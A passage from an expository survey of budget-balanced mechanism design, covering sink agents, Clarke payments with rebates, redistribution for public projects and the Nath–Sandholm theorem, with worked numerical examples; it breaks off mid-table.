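The sink can receive a large sum, and Guo and colleagues expect the other members to envy it. They analyse a variant they call FaltingsFair, which divides the payments among everyone. Agent i pays each other agent j 1/n of the Clarke payment that i would have made with j as the sink. Every payment goes from one member to another, so the budget balances. Faltings had already described these payments in an unpublished paper and in his patent. The same formula can be read as a Clarke payment with a rebate. Other economists used rebates to reduce the surplus without giving up efficiency.

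Agent 1 would pay 20 if agent 2 were the sink and 30 if agent 3 were. In the variant, agent 1 therefore pays 6.7 to agent 2 and 10 to agent 3, whatever the draw. The draw still determines whose preferences the group ignores when it chooses between A and B. The average utilities remain 10, 16.7 and 16.7.

This change makes honesty and participation optimal only before the draw. If the neighbours draw agent 1 and choose B, agent 1 has paid 16.7 and received nothing, and may regret both the report and taking part. With a single sink, by contrast, an honest report is best whoever is drawn. The averages in FaltingsFair are over the draw alone, so honesty is best on average whatever the others report. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how likely different valuations are.

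### What the recipient stands to gain

The proofs assume that the options and the list of participants are fixed, so a recipient who can change either may be able to increase the payments. In *Budget Balance in Social Choice*, Faltings (2006) gives the example of an airport that auctions two runway slots to four airlines, which value a slot at $10, $8, $3 and $1. The two highest bidders pay $3 each, so the airport earns $6. If it closes a runway on the pretext of maintenance and offers only one slot, it earns $8, and the airlines' combined gain falls from $12 to $2. In a patent, Faltings makes the same complaint about governments that profit from scarce radio spectrum.

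Faltings's answer is to pay the airport only through ordinary fees, so that it would earn more by handling more flights, and to give the auction money to a randomly excluded airline. With two slots, the airlines would then get a total of 11, 13, 18 or 18, depending on which one is excluded. The average is 15, which is less than the 18 that the best allocation is worth but more than the 12 that the auction leaves them.

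A recipient might also interfere with the bids. In a second-price auction where the two highest values are 20 and 15, a seller who secretly enters a bid of 19 raises the price from 15 to 19. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this, because it concerns only what bidders report about their own preferences. A sink drawn after all the reports are in cannot interfere this way.

But the sink may have made a deal with another member beforehand. Suppose the neighbours know in advance that agent 3 will be the sink. Agent 2, who values B at 30, can report 39 instead. A still wins, so agent 2 loses nothing by lying, but agent 1 now pays 39 instead of 30. Agents 2 and 3 can split the extra 9.

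Drawing the sink at random does not stop agents 2 and 3 from colluding. They can both report 100 for B and agree to share the proceeds. B then wins whoever the sink is. If agent 2 or agent 3 is the sink, the other pays a charge of 40, which stays within the pair. Together they get 50 every time, instead of the 33.3 they would expect from honest reports, and agent 1 gets nothing. A random draw is more useful in a large group. Among 100 members, one of a given pair is the sink only 2 per cent of the time, so the pair would rarely get its charges back. Two members who exaggerate together could still reduce each other's charges, as they could under the Clarke mechanism.

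In the patent, Faltings suggests charging every member their full reported gain from the decision, and claims that no group could then profit from collusion. This discourages exaggeration but, as Faltings admits, gives members a reason to understate their values. The claim about collusion is also too strong, because bidders who pay their own bids can gain by agreeing to bid low.

### Whether it is fair to ignore someone

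An excluded airline gets no slot, however much it needs one. If the airline that values a slot at 10 is the sink, it receives 2 in compensation. Faltings argues in his patent that taking part is still voluntary, because the airline is no worse off than if it had stayed away and let the others decide, but that is weak reassurance for an airline that needs a slot to operate.

One reply is that everyone runs the same risk. Mishra and Sharma require that members with equal valuations have equal chances of getting the object and make equal payments, and choosing the sink at random meets this condition. They consider equal treatment especially important for heirs dividing an estate, who might reject an unequal procedure or go to court over it. Equal chances can still produce unequal results, and the agent with reason to complain is not always the sink. Agent 3 does best as the sink, with a utility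 of 30, while agent 1 does worst.

Faltings suggests excluding different members from different parts of a decision. An airline might have no say over the slots at one airport but count fully at the others, and it could receive the money collected at the airport where it has no say. The group must decide who is excluded from which part before it collects the reports. If the parts depend on one another, as when a flight needs a slot at both ends, the procedure must also keep the airline's requests elsewhere from affecting the part where it is excluded. The three neighbours have only one choice to make about one strip of land, so one of them has to be left out entirely.

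## Returning the surplus without changing incentives (1997–2026)

A random sink keeps all the money in the group but sometimes leads it to choose the wrong option. The group can instead always make the efficient choice, collect Clarke payments and give back as much of the surplus as possible. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, traces this idea to work that Laffont and Maskin published in 1979. If agent i receives a rebate rᵢ, the payment becomes

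pᵢ(v) = W(v₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(v)) − rᵢ(v₋ᵢ).

The Clarke payment minus a rebate rᵢ is a Groves payment with hᵢ = W(v₋ᵢ) − rᵢ, so honesty remains optimal as long as each agent's rebate depends only on the others' reports. On any domain where only Groves payments make efficient choice strategy-proof, every efficient and strategy-proof mechanism is the Clarke mechanism with rebates of this kind. Some rebates may be negative, making them extra charges.

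Dividing the surplus equally gives agents a reason to misreport their values. Suppose four people jointly own an object that they value at 10, 8, 6 and 4. If they bid these values in a second-price auction, the first wins the object and pays 8. If each of the four then received a quarter of that money, the second bidder could raise his share from 2 to almost 2.50 by bidding 9.90 instead of 8.

### Rebates from a guaranteed surplus

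Martin Bailey proposed a safe rebate in *The Demand Revealing Process: To Distribute the Surplus* (1997). Each agent receives 1/n of the surplus that the Clarke mechanism would have collected from the others if that agent had been absent. Ruggiero Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006) uses a different amount. Write R(v) for the Clarke surplus at the profile v. Cavallo's rebate is

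rᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = (1/n) × the smallest value of R(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) over all reports v′ᵢ that agent i could make.

The actual surplus is at least as large as this minimum, so each agent receives at most 1/n of the actual surplus and the rebates cannot cause a deficit. If Clarke payments never run a deficit, the rebates are never negative, so they make nobody less willing to take part.

In an auction of one object, Bailey's and Cavallo's rebates are the same. The price is lowest when bidder i bids zero, and it then equals the second-highest of the other bids. For the four owners, the results are as follows:

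| Bid | Second-highest other bid | Rebate | Utility, Clarke | Utility, Clarke with rebates | Average utility, random sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | 2 | 9 | 9.5 |

The rebates return 7 of the 8 that the auction collects. The random sink does slightly better on average, although the object goes to the second bidder a quarter of the time.

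Whether the rebates or a random sink loses less depends on the gaps between the bids. If the bids in descending order are b₁, b₂, b₃, …, the rebates leave a surplus of 2(b₂ − b₃)/n, while a random sink loses (b₁ − b₂)/n on average. If the highest bidder valued the object at 16 instead of 10, the sink would lose 2 on average, while the rebates would still leave a surplus of 1.

Outside auctions, Bailey's rebates can cause a deficit. The three neighbours value option A at 40, 0 and 0 and option B at 0, 30 and 20. If agent 3 instead valued A at 40 and B at 0, A would win with or without any one of them, so nobody would pay. But without agent 1, agent 3 would pay 30 for outvoting agent 2, and without agent 3, agent 1 would pay the same amount. Bailey's rule would therefore give agents 1 and 3 rebates of 10 each, with no payments collected to fund them.

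### Why the neighbours get nothing back

Cavallo's rebates avoid this deficit, but they return none of the neighbours' original surplus of 30. Agent 2's rebate depends on agent 1's 40 for A and agent 3's 20 for B. If agent 2 also reported 40 for A, A would win by 80 to 20 and nobody's absence would change the result. The surplus would then be zero, so agent 2's rebate is zero. Agent 3 could also remove the surplus by reporting 40 for A, and agent 1 could do so by reporting no preference, so their rebates are zero too.

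An agent who may report any valuation can always support the others' favourite option so strongly that no single agent is pivotal, which leaves no surplus. Cavallo proved that, in this setting, no mechanism can pay rebates if it is efficient and strategy-proof and guarantees voluntary participation and no deficit. Suppose agents may have any non-negative valuations. An agent who values every option at zero gains nothing under the Clarke mechanism, so a negative rebate would make that agent worse off than staying out. Since an agent's rebate doesn't depend on its own report, the rebate can never be negative. If one agent makes the report that removes the surplus, every rebate must therefore be zero. That agent's rebate must also be zero at every other report it could make, because its report doesn't affect its rebate.

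Bidders cannot remove the surplus in this way, because each values only what he wins. Two people who want the same object are bound to conflict, whatever a third person reports. The same is true to a lesser extent when several goods are for sale. In Cavallo's example of three agents and two different goods, the Clarke payments total 11 and the rebates return 9.67.

### The best guarantee for identical objects

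Cavallo's rebates return only half the payment if only two of four bidders want the object. With bids of 10, 8, 0 and 0, for example, they return 4 of the 8 collected. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer, and independently Moulin, looked for the rebates that do best in the worst case, and they published their full results separately in 2009. In their model, n bidders each want one of m identical objects, which go to the m highest bidders. The Clarke mechanism charges each winner the highest losing bid.

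Moulin measures a mechanism by the largest share of W(v), the value of the efficient allocation, that can be left as surplus. For one object, the smallest share that any no-deficit Groves mechanism can achieve is

L = (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1).

The alternating sums that proved the impossibility of budget balance also show that no rebates can do better. Let each bidder value the object at either 0 or 1. W is 0 if everyone values it at 0, and 1 at every other profile. If we add W where an even number of bidders value the object at 1 and subtract it elsewhere, the sum is −1. The same alternating sum of the surpluses is −(n − 1) times this, or n − 1. The surplus must be zero when everyone values the object at 0, because any loss would be infinitely large relative to W. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 other profiles with a plus sign, and if no profile has a deficit, their surpluses must add up to at least n − 1.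 At least one of these surpluses is therefore no smaller than the average, L = (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1).

For four bidders, L is 3/7. The rebates that achieve it pay each bidder 2/7 of the second-highest other bid minus 1/7 of the third-highest, which leaves a surplus of

(3/7)(b₂ − b₃ + b₄).

The surplus left after rebates is never negative and never more than 3/7 of b₂. With bids of 10, 8, 0 and 0, it is 3.43, less than the 4 left under Cavallo's rebates. With bids of 10, 8, 6 and 4, it is 2.57, more than the 1 left under Cavallo's. The first example contradicts Cavallo's claim that no mechanism of this kind that treats agents alike could ever leave them better off than his.

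The largest possible losses for one object, as percentages of its value to the highest bidder, are:

| Bidders | Cavallo's rebates | Rebates with the best guarantee | Random sink, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 28.6 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

From six bidders on, the group can guarantee more by returning the money than by excluding somebody at random.

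With m objects, and with voluntary participation, the smallest possible loss is

L(n, m) = (n−1 choose m) / Σⱼ (n−1 choose j), where j runs from m to n − 1.

If xⱼ is the j-th highest of the other bids, a rebate that achieves it is

rᵢ = Σⱼ (−1)ʲ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ [m L(n, m)/(j L(n, j))] xⱼ, where j runs from m + 1 to n − 1.

Guo and Conitzer reached the same rebates with a different aim, to return the largest guaranteed fraction of the Clarke payments. Moulin objects that these payments can be tiny compared with the value of the objects, so the fraction returned does not measure how much the group loses. If the highest bidder values an object at 1,000 and the second-highest at 1, the group loses only a thousandth of the value even when none of the money is returned.

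The problem is harder when the objects differ. In *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects*, Gujar and Narahari (2011) proved that rebates linear in the others' bids cannot guarantee to return any fraction of the money. They proposed a nonlinear rule instead. In *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Heterogeneous-Item Auctions with Unit Demand*, Guo (2012) proved that this rule has the same guarantee as for identical objects.

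### The price of voluntary participation

For one object, the best rebates never leave anyone worse off than staying out. With two or more objects, a group can guarantee a smaller loss if it accepts that some members may end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

The difference is greatest when only one bidder will go without an object. Suppose three people bid for two objects. Any of them could bring the price down to zero by bidding zero, so rebates that keep participation voluntary must all be zero, for the same reason as with the neighbours. If all three bid 10, the two winners pay 10 each and the group loses 20, the entire value of the objects. If participation need not be voluntary, Moulin's best rebate is 3/5 of the lower of the other two bids minus 1/5 of the higher. When all three bid 10, each person gets 4 back and the loss falls to 8. But if the bids are 10, 0 and 0, the two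 people who value an object at nothing must each pay 2.

For six bidders and three objects, the best rebate scheme loses 5/8 of the value in the worst case if participation must be voluntary, and 5/13 otherwise. If there are two-thirds as many objects as bidders, any scheme with voluntary participation sometimes loses at least half of the value, however many bidders there are. Without the voluntary participation requirement, the best scheme for n bidders loses at most 4/(3√n) of the value, for any number of objects.

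Moulin credits Jason Hartline with an alternative that resembles a sink agent. With m objects, one person receives one without bidding and collects the money from an auction of the other m − 1. This balances the budget, keeps participation voluntary and loses at most 1/m of the value. For 100 bidders and 50 objects, the loss is at most 2 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the best rebates without voluntary participation. The person who doesn't bid may not want the object much, so the allocation is not always efficient.

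### Mechanisms that no rebate can improve

A mechanism with a good guarantee can still be wasteful at ordinary profiles. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) therefore compares no-deficit Groves mechanisms at every profile. One mechanism collectively dominates another if the agents' total utility is never lower under it and is sometimes higher. It individually dominates the other if no agent's utility is ever lower under it and at least one agent's is sometimes higher. A mechanism is undominated if no other no-deficit Groves mechanism dominates it.

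They proved that a mechanism is individually undominated exactly when each rebate is as large as it can be without risking a deficit, given the rules for the other rebates. Equivalently, whatever the others report, each agent has a report that brings the remaining surplus to zero or arbitrarily close to it. Cavallo's rebates meet this condition in a single-object auction, because a bidder who matches the second-highest of the others' bids makes the second- and third-highest bids overall equal, which leaves no surplus. They are also collectively undominated in this auction.

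The linear rebates with the best guarantee can fail the test. With bids of 10, 8, 6 and 4, they leave 2.57 of the surplus undistributed. The group can apply Cavallo's method again to this remainder, giving each bidder a quarter of the smallest remainder that any bid of theirs could produce. This returns another 1.07 and leaves 1.50, without weakening the guarantee. Guo, Markakis and colleagues showed that repeating the step leads towards an individually undominated mechanism.

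Moulin proved in 1986 that the Clarke mechanism is undominated when a group chooses from a fixed list of costless options and agents may value them in any way. The neighbours could therefore lower their losses at some profiles only by raising them at others, even if they gave up voluntary participation. Guo, Markakis and colleagues extended the result to public projects whose cost the members share equally.

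### Public projects

The three farmers value an irrigation channel at 70, 20 and 10, and it costs 90. W is again the larger of the cost C and the total value T. Cavallo's rebates are always zero for such projects, so they cannot raise the Clarke mechanism's guarantee of 1/n of W. In *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems* (2012), Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues asked what share of W other rebates could guarantee if participation did not have to be voluntary.

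For three agents, they found a mechanism that guarantees two-thirds of W and proved that none can do better. A simpler one with the same guarantee is due to Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. If the other two farmers' values are x and y, with x no larger than y, the Groves term for a cost of 90 is

hᵢ = 60 + (2/3) max(x + y − 90, 0) + (1/6) max(5x + 3y − 180, 0).

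Including their cost shares of 30 each, the farmers pay 60, 23.3 and 21.7, for a total of 105. The Clarke mechanism collects 120, so the new mechanism halves the surplus from 30 to 15. If all three valued the channel at 90, however, nobody would be pivotal and the Clarke mechanism would collect only the cost, while the new mechanism would charge each farmer another 30. The new mechanism achieves its better guarantee by incurring losses at profiles where the Clarke mechanism has none.

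Upper limits on the guarantee come from another alternating sum. Suppose four agents consider a project that costs 100, and each values it at either 0 or 50. W is 100 with up to two supporters, 150 with three and 200 with four. The alternating sum over the 16 profiles is

100 − 4 × 100 + 6 × 100 − 4 × 150 + 200 = −100,

so the alternating sum of the surpluses is 300. The surpluses at the eight profiles with no supporters, two or four must therefore add up to at least 300. W adds up to 900 at these profiles, so at one or more of them the group loses at least a third of W.

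Naroditskiy and colleagues used profiles of this kind for every n, with each agent valuing the project at either zero or C/b, where b is n/2 rounded down. Adding many other profiles to their calculations never lowered the limit, so they conjectured that some mechanism always reaches it. The limits approach 1 as n grows, which suggested a large group could avoid almost all waste.

For years, the best mechanisms for more than three agents stayed well below the limits. *An Asymptotically Optimal VCG Redistribution Mechanism for the Public Project Problem* (Guo, 2019) presented a mechanism that guarantees (n + 1)/(2n), which falls towards one half as the number of agents grows. The best earlier guarantee for very large groups was 0.102.

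Researchers then turned to neural networks, and *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) describes rebates trained this way. However, random samples of profiles can miss the worst ones. One of Guo's later designs for ten agents seemed to guarantee 0.765 when tested on 10,000 random profiles, but its true guarantee was 0.685.

In the 2023 work, Guo solved this problem by representing hᵢ with a small piecewise-linear network. An exact optimisation program can then find the profile at which the network most violates the no-deficit condition or the target guarantee. Guo added that profile to the training data, retrained the network and repeated the search. Adding a small constant to hᵢ at the end removes any remaining deficit. The exact search is slow, so Guo trained large networks and removed most of their units before running it. The final network for four agents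 has only five hidden units.

These are the resulting guarantees, as fractions of W:

| Agents | Upper limit | Guo's 2019 formula | Neural networks | Random sink, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.600 | 0.714 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.722 | 0.583 | 0.715 | 0.833 |
| 7 | 0.748 | 0.571 | 0.713 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.690 | 0.900 |
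| 20 | 0.837 | 0.525 | 0.547 | 0.950 |

For four and five agents, the networks come within 0.0001 of the limit, so the conjecture holds for practical purposes in those cases. The table's limits for 6 and 10 agents come from the alternating sum. The formula that Naroditskiy and colleagues printed for 6, 10, 14 and so on gives higher limits, such as 0.868 for six agents, apparently because it adds a 2 that it should subtract. Guo compared the networks with the printed limits and reported a gap of 0.153 for six agents, but the gap from the corrected limit is about 0.007.

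With four or more agents, the random sink guarantees more than any efficient mechanism can. The alternating sum shows that in large groups, any efficient mechanism must lose about 0.8/√n of W at some profile, which is about 8 per cent for 100 agents. The random sink loses at most 1 per cent on average with that many agents.

### Estimating the error of an estimate

In 2019 Guo also found a mechanism whose guarantee tends to 1, but only if every value is a fraction of the cost with a denominator within a fixed limit. If a bridge costs a million dollars and people value it in whole dollars, the limit is a million, and the result is useful only for groups many times larger than that. Without the limit, the mechanism can fail badly. If everyone values the project at C/n, it collects almost three times W.

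Guo's *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* removed this restriction in October 2026. It proves that efficient, strategy-proof mechanisms that never run a deficit can guarantee a fraction 1 − O(1/log log n) of W, whatever the agents' values between zero and the cost. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which Guo reworked with AI assistance.

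The construction starts from payments that would balance the budget exactly. Let G = max(C − T, 0) be the shortfall, the amount by which the total value falls short of the cost, so that W = T + G. If T₋ᵢ is the others' total value, the terms

hᵢ = T₋ᵢ + ((n − 1)/n) G

add up to (n − 1)W, which leaves no surplus. But G depends on agent i's own report, so the mechanism has to estimate it from the others' reports. It replaces the missing report with one drawn at random and averages over all possible draws.

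Suppose 1,000 residents consider a bridge that costs $1,000,000. Half value it at $2,000 and half at nothing, so the total equals the cost and the true shortfall is zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the draw include the resident's own report. When a report of $2,000 is missing and the draw is zero, the estimated total is $2,000 too low, so the estimated shortfall is $2,000. The opposite mistake makes the total $2,000 too high, but a shortfall cannot be negative, so the mistakes don't cancel. Each happens a quarter of the time, so the average estimated shortfall is $500. Across all residents, this error would leave a surplus of almost $500,000, half the value of the decision.

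The mechanism can calculate how large this error would be for any given total. It doesn't know the total without using the missing report, but it can estimate the error in the same way as it estimated the shortfall, by filling in the report with a random draw. Subtracting the estimated error leaves a smaller one, which the mechanism estimates in turn. In the example, the error falls from $500 to $250 after the second round and $187.50 after the third. Guo proved that after k rounds it is never more than

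T/(nHₖ), where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

Hₖ grows without limit, so the error becomes as small a fraction of the average report as we like.

### Where complex analysis comes in

The shortfall falls steadily as the total rises and then stays at zero, and repeated averaging turns this simple shape into a complicated one. Guo therefore writes the shortfall function as a combination of a straight line and cosine waves of every frequency u. Averaging over the draws doesn't affect the straight line, and it multiplies each wave by a number

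λ(u) = |(1/n) Σⱼ e^(iuvⱼ)|²,

where vⱼ is agent j's value for the project and i is the square root of −1. To picture λ(u), draw an arrow of length 1 for each agent at the angle uvⱼ. The squared length of the average arrow is λ(u), which is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. Each round of correction multiplies the error in a wave by 1 − λ(u), so the error after k rounds is at most

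(1/π) ∫ (1 − λ(u))ᵏ/u² du, over all u from 0 to infinity.

Corrections work well at frequencies where λ(u) is close to 1 but do nothing where it is 0. The proof has to show that the bad frequencies contribute little to the integral. It uses two inequalities:

(1 − λ)ᵏ ≤ −log λ/Hₖ and (1/π) ∫ −log λ(u)/u² du ≤ T/n.

Together they give the bound on the error. The first follows from the series for the logarithm. The second would fail if λ(u) were too close to zero over too wide a range of frequencies, and Guo needs complex analysis to rule this out.

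If we replace u by a complex number with a positive imaginary part, the average of the arrows is still at most 1 in size. At u = iy, it is the average of the real numbers e^(−yvⱼ), which is at least e^(−yT/n). The Poisson–Jensen inequality relates the size of such a function at a point like iy to its sizes along the real line. The function therefore can't be very small on too much of the real line, because it would then have to be smaller at iy than this lower bound allows.

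### What the rate means for real groups

The actual mechanism may not draw agent i's own report when it calculates agent i's payment. Leaving that report out adds an error that can double with each round, so a group of a given size can use only a limited number of rounds. The mechanism also charges each agent a small extra amount, based on the others' total, to make sure that the remaining error never causes a deficit. The final guarantee is

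1 − 2(1/Hₖ + 4k2ᵏ/n).

With the best choice of k, the new guarantee is positive only for groups of more than about 10,300 people. It is about 26 per cent of W for a million people and about 43 per cent for the world's population. Guo's 2019 formula guarantees slightly more than half of W for a group of any size, and the new guarantee overtakes it only at about 150 trillion people. A guarantee of 90 per cent would require a group whose size has more than 80 million digits.

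Guo does not know whether the bounds in the proof are tight, so the mechanism may do better than these figures. In the bridge example, the error falls roughly as 1/√k, much faster than 1/Hₖ. Calculating the payments exactly is slow for a large group. A faster version estimates them from random samples and keeps honesty optimal, but it avoids a deficit only on average.

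## Why a balanced mechanism must ignore someone (2016–2026)

Rebates keep the choice efficient but leave some money undistributed. Using a sink agent keeps all the money in the group, but the mechanism ignores that agent's report. Nath and Sandholm proved in 2016 that no mechanism in a large class both balances the budget and takes every agent's report into account, even if it is allowed to sometimes miss the best option.

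In their model, an agent's value for an option can be any number strictly between −M/2 and M/2, so M is the width of the range. Their theorem concerns neutral mechanisms, which treat all options alike. In its final form, published in 2019, the theorem is as follows:

If there are at least three options, every deterministic, strategy-proof, budget-balanced and neutral mechanism has at least one sink agent.

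Green and Laffont had shown that a strategy-proof mechanism with a balanced budget cannot always choose efficiently, but they had not shown what it must give up. For example, their result left open whether it could give some members less weight than others. An efficient rule takes everyone's valuation into account, so with three or more options the new theorem implies the old one. The main advance is that the new theorem does not assume efficiency, rather than that it allows limits on valuations, since the old impossibility already held on any short interval around zero.

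### Why the weights cannot all be positive

The proof begins with Mishra and Sen's version of Roberts' theorem, by which a neutral, strategy-proof f must maximise a weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(a). By revenue equivalence, an agent with a positive weight pays

pᵢ(v) = hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − (1/wᵢ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼvⱼ(f(v)).

Agent i's reward is the amount after the minus sign. If every weight is positive, the budget balances only if the terms hᵢ add up to the total reward at every profile. The alternating sum from the proof of the old theorem cancels every hᵢ here too, so the alternating sum of the rewards must be zero.

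Nath and Sandholm choose profiles at which it is not. Suppose three neighbours have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and options B and C are worth nothing to any of them. Option A is worth 4 or 0 to agent 1, 6 or 0 to agent 2, and −10 or −9 to agent 3. A wins only if agents 1 and 2 both give their high reports, since its weighted total is then at least 8 + 6 − 10 = 4, and otherwise at most 8 − 9 = −1. At the other six profiles B or C wins and all the rewards are zero. These are the rewards when A wins:

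| Agent 3's value for A | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 | Reward to agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | −2 | 14 | 10 |
| −9 | −1.5 | −1 | 14 | 11.5 |

The two profiles differ in one report, so they have opposite signs in the alternating sum, which has absolute value 1.5. Because this sum is not zero, no functions hᵢ can balance the budget at all eight profiles.

The same construction works for any number of agents and any positive weights. A slight change in one agent's report changes the others' rewards but not the choice, and A wins only if all the others give their high reports. The contradiction disappears if some agent has zero weight, because that agent's payment can be any function of everyone else's reports and so can offset whatever the others pay.

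If the others make Clarke payments, the sink never pays anything but may still be worse off than with no decision. In the earlier example, where one neighbour opposes a fence and two want it, the objector gets no compensation if they are the sink, because neither of the others is pivotal.

### Two options, or options with different standing

The 2016 preprint stated the theorem without requiring at least three options, but the theorem is false with two. A majority vote among an odd number of people is deterministic, strategy-proof and neutral, needs no payments and ignores nobody.

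Voting may even be the best choice in that case. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner study a committee that accepts or rejects a proposal, and they count as a loss any money that leaves the committee. They compare strategy-proof rules that treat the members alike. If the distribution of preferences meets a regularity condition, the best of these rules on average has no payments and accepts the proposal if enough members vote for it.

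In a large group whose values are normally distributed around zero, for example, the Clarke mechanism wastes about half of the group's gain from honest reports, while a majority vote achieves about four-fifths of it. A sink chosen in advance would do better still, because ignoring one person in thousands loses almost none of the gain, but it does not treat the members alike.

Without neutrality, a group could reduce three options to two. If the neighbours decide between A and B by majority and never consider C, their mechanism is balanced and strategy-proof without a sink. If agents may have any valuations, requiring that every option can win is enough to prevent this. Roberts' theorem then implies that the rule is an affine maximizer, and the fixed bonuses cancel in the alternating sum, so some weight must again be zero. If valuations are limited to a bounded range, Roberts' theorem can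 fail unless the rule is neutral, so Nath and Sandholm assume neutrality.

Many groups do not want to treat their options alike, because one option is to leave things as they are. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023), in *Binary public decisions with a status quo*, study a choice between a status quo and one alternative. They look for strategy-proof mechanisms that never run a deficit, keep participation voluntary and are not dominated by another such mechanism. There are infinitely many, but only one treats the members alike, and it makes the change only if everyone agrees. Because every member has a veto, none is a sink, but one member's mild objection can block a change that is worth a great deal to the rest.

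The theorem also assumes that an agent's value for one option does not restrict its values for the other options. The three residents who chose the size of a park did not meet this condition because their valuations were quadratic, and they could choose efficiently, balance the budget and count every report.

### How much a single sink can lose

Nath and Sandholm measure a mechanism by the most value it can lose at any profile, divided by nM. Let k be the sink, let a* be the efficient option, and let f(v) be the best option for the others. The lost value is

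[vₖ(a*) − vₖ(f(v))] + [Σⱼ≠ₖ vⱼ(a*) − Σⱼ≠ₖ vⱼ(f(v))].

The first bracket is less than M, because any agent's values for two options differ by less than M. The second is never positive, because f(v) is the best option for the others. The group therefore loses less than M, and the measure is at most 1/n.

The loss can come as close to M as we like. Suppose M is 100 and ten friends are choosing a film. Nine of them very slightly prefer film B, while the tenth, the sink, would give up almost 100 to see film A. The group chooses B and loses almost 100 in total value, which is a tenth of nM.

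No other mechanism covered by the theorem does better. A second sink with the same tastes as the first would double the loss, and unequal weights among the remaining members also increase it. Suppose one friend has a weight of 2 and prefers B by slightly more than 50, while another has a weight of 1 and prefers A by almost 100. The mechanism chooses B because the first friend's preference counts double. If the sink also prefers A by almost 100, this choice loses almost 100 + 100 − 50 = 150.

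The 1/n figure falls as the group grows only because the same possible loss is divided among more people, so a larger group does not protect the person ignored. A fixed sink also does not guarantee any particular fraction of the attainable value, because the other agents may be almost indifferent between the options. Nath and Sandholm avoid measuring efficiency by such fractions, partly because they allow negative valuations.

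### Why a surplus does not improve the rate

A group might do better by accepting a small surplus in return for fewer wrong choices. Nath and Sandholm therefore consider the weighted sum

λ × (lost value) + (1 − λ) × |Σᵢ pᵢ(v)|,

where λ is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. They take the worst case over all profiles, divide it by nM and let M grow without limit. They prove that no deterministic, strategy-proof and neutral mechanism can make the result fall faster than 1/n.

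A mechanism with a sink can lose almost M by choosing the wrong option. Giving the sink a tiny weight instead of none would barely help, since another member's slight preference could still override the sink's strong one. Equal weights remove this loss but can create a larger surplus or deficit. Suppose each member either values A at nearly M/2 and B at nearly −M/2, or the reverse, and nobody likes the other options. The alternating sum then shows that any efficient mechanism must have a surplus or deficit of at least about 0.4√n × M at some profile. With 100 members, that is about 4M, four times the largest loss from using a sink.

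The theorem concerns only the rate, so a mechanism that allows a surplus might still reduce the combined loss by a constant factor. The theorem also assumes that members can value the options in any way. When bidders want identical objects and care only about winning one, rebates make the possible loss shrink much faster than 1/n.

### Drawing the sink at random

Since a balanced mechanism must ignore someone, the group can choose that person, the sink, at random. Nath and Sandholm show that with two options, a random sink leads to a loss of at most ⌈n/2⌉ × M/n on average, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. In their measure this is about 1/(2n), half the loss with a fixed sink.

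Suppose M is 100, three of five friends prefer film A by 98 each, and the other two prefer film B by 99 each. A is better by 294 − 198 = 96. If the draw excludes one of A's supporters, B wins by 198 to 196 and the group loses 96. If it excludes one of B's supporters, A wins and the group loses nothing. The average loss is three-fifths of 96, or 57.6. It cannot be much higher, because if many more members strongly supported A, its lead would be too large for one person's absence to reverse.

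This advantage can vanish when there are more options than members. Suppose three friends choose among four films:

| | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | −49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Film B | 49 | −49 | 49 | 49 |
| Film C | 49 | 49 | −49 | 49 |
| Film D | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 |

Film D suits everyone. But if friend 1 is the sink, the other two prefer A to D by 98 to 96. By the same margin, the other two prefer B if friend 2 is the sink and C if friend 3 is. The group loses 95 whoever the sink is, so changing each friend's probability of being the sink would not help. The sink also gets no money, because the other two agree on the film, so neither is pivotal and neither pays.

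The group could try to improve the draw by looking at the reports first, but Nath and Sandholm's rule of preferring a sink whose report could not change the choice gives members a reason to lie. The rule calls an agent irrelevant if the others' favourite option leads every other option by more than M, and draws the sink at random if nobody is irrelevant. In their example, with M at 100 again, the valuations are:

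| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Agent 2 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Agent 3, one valuation | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Agent 3, another valuation | 0 | −50 | 50 |

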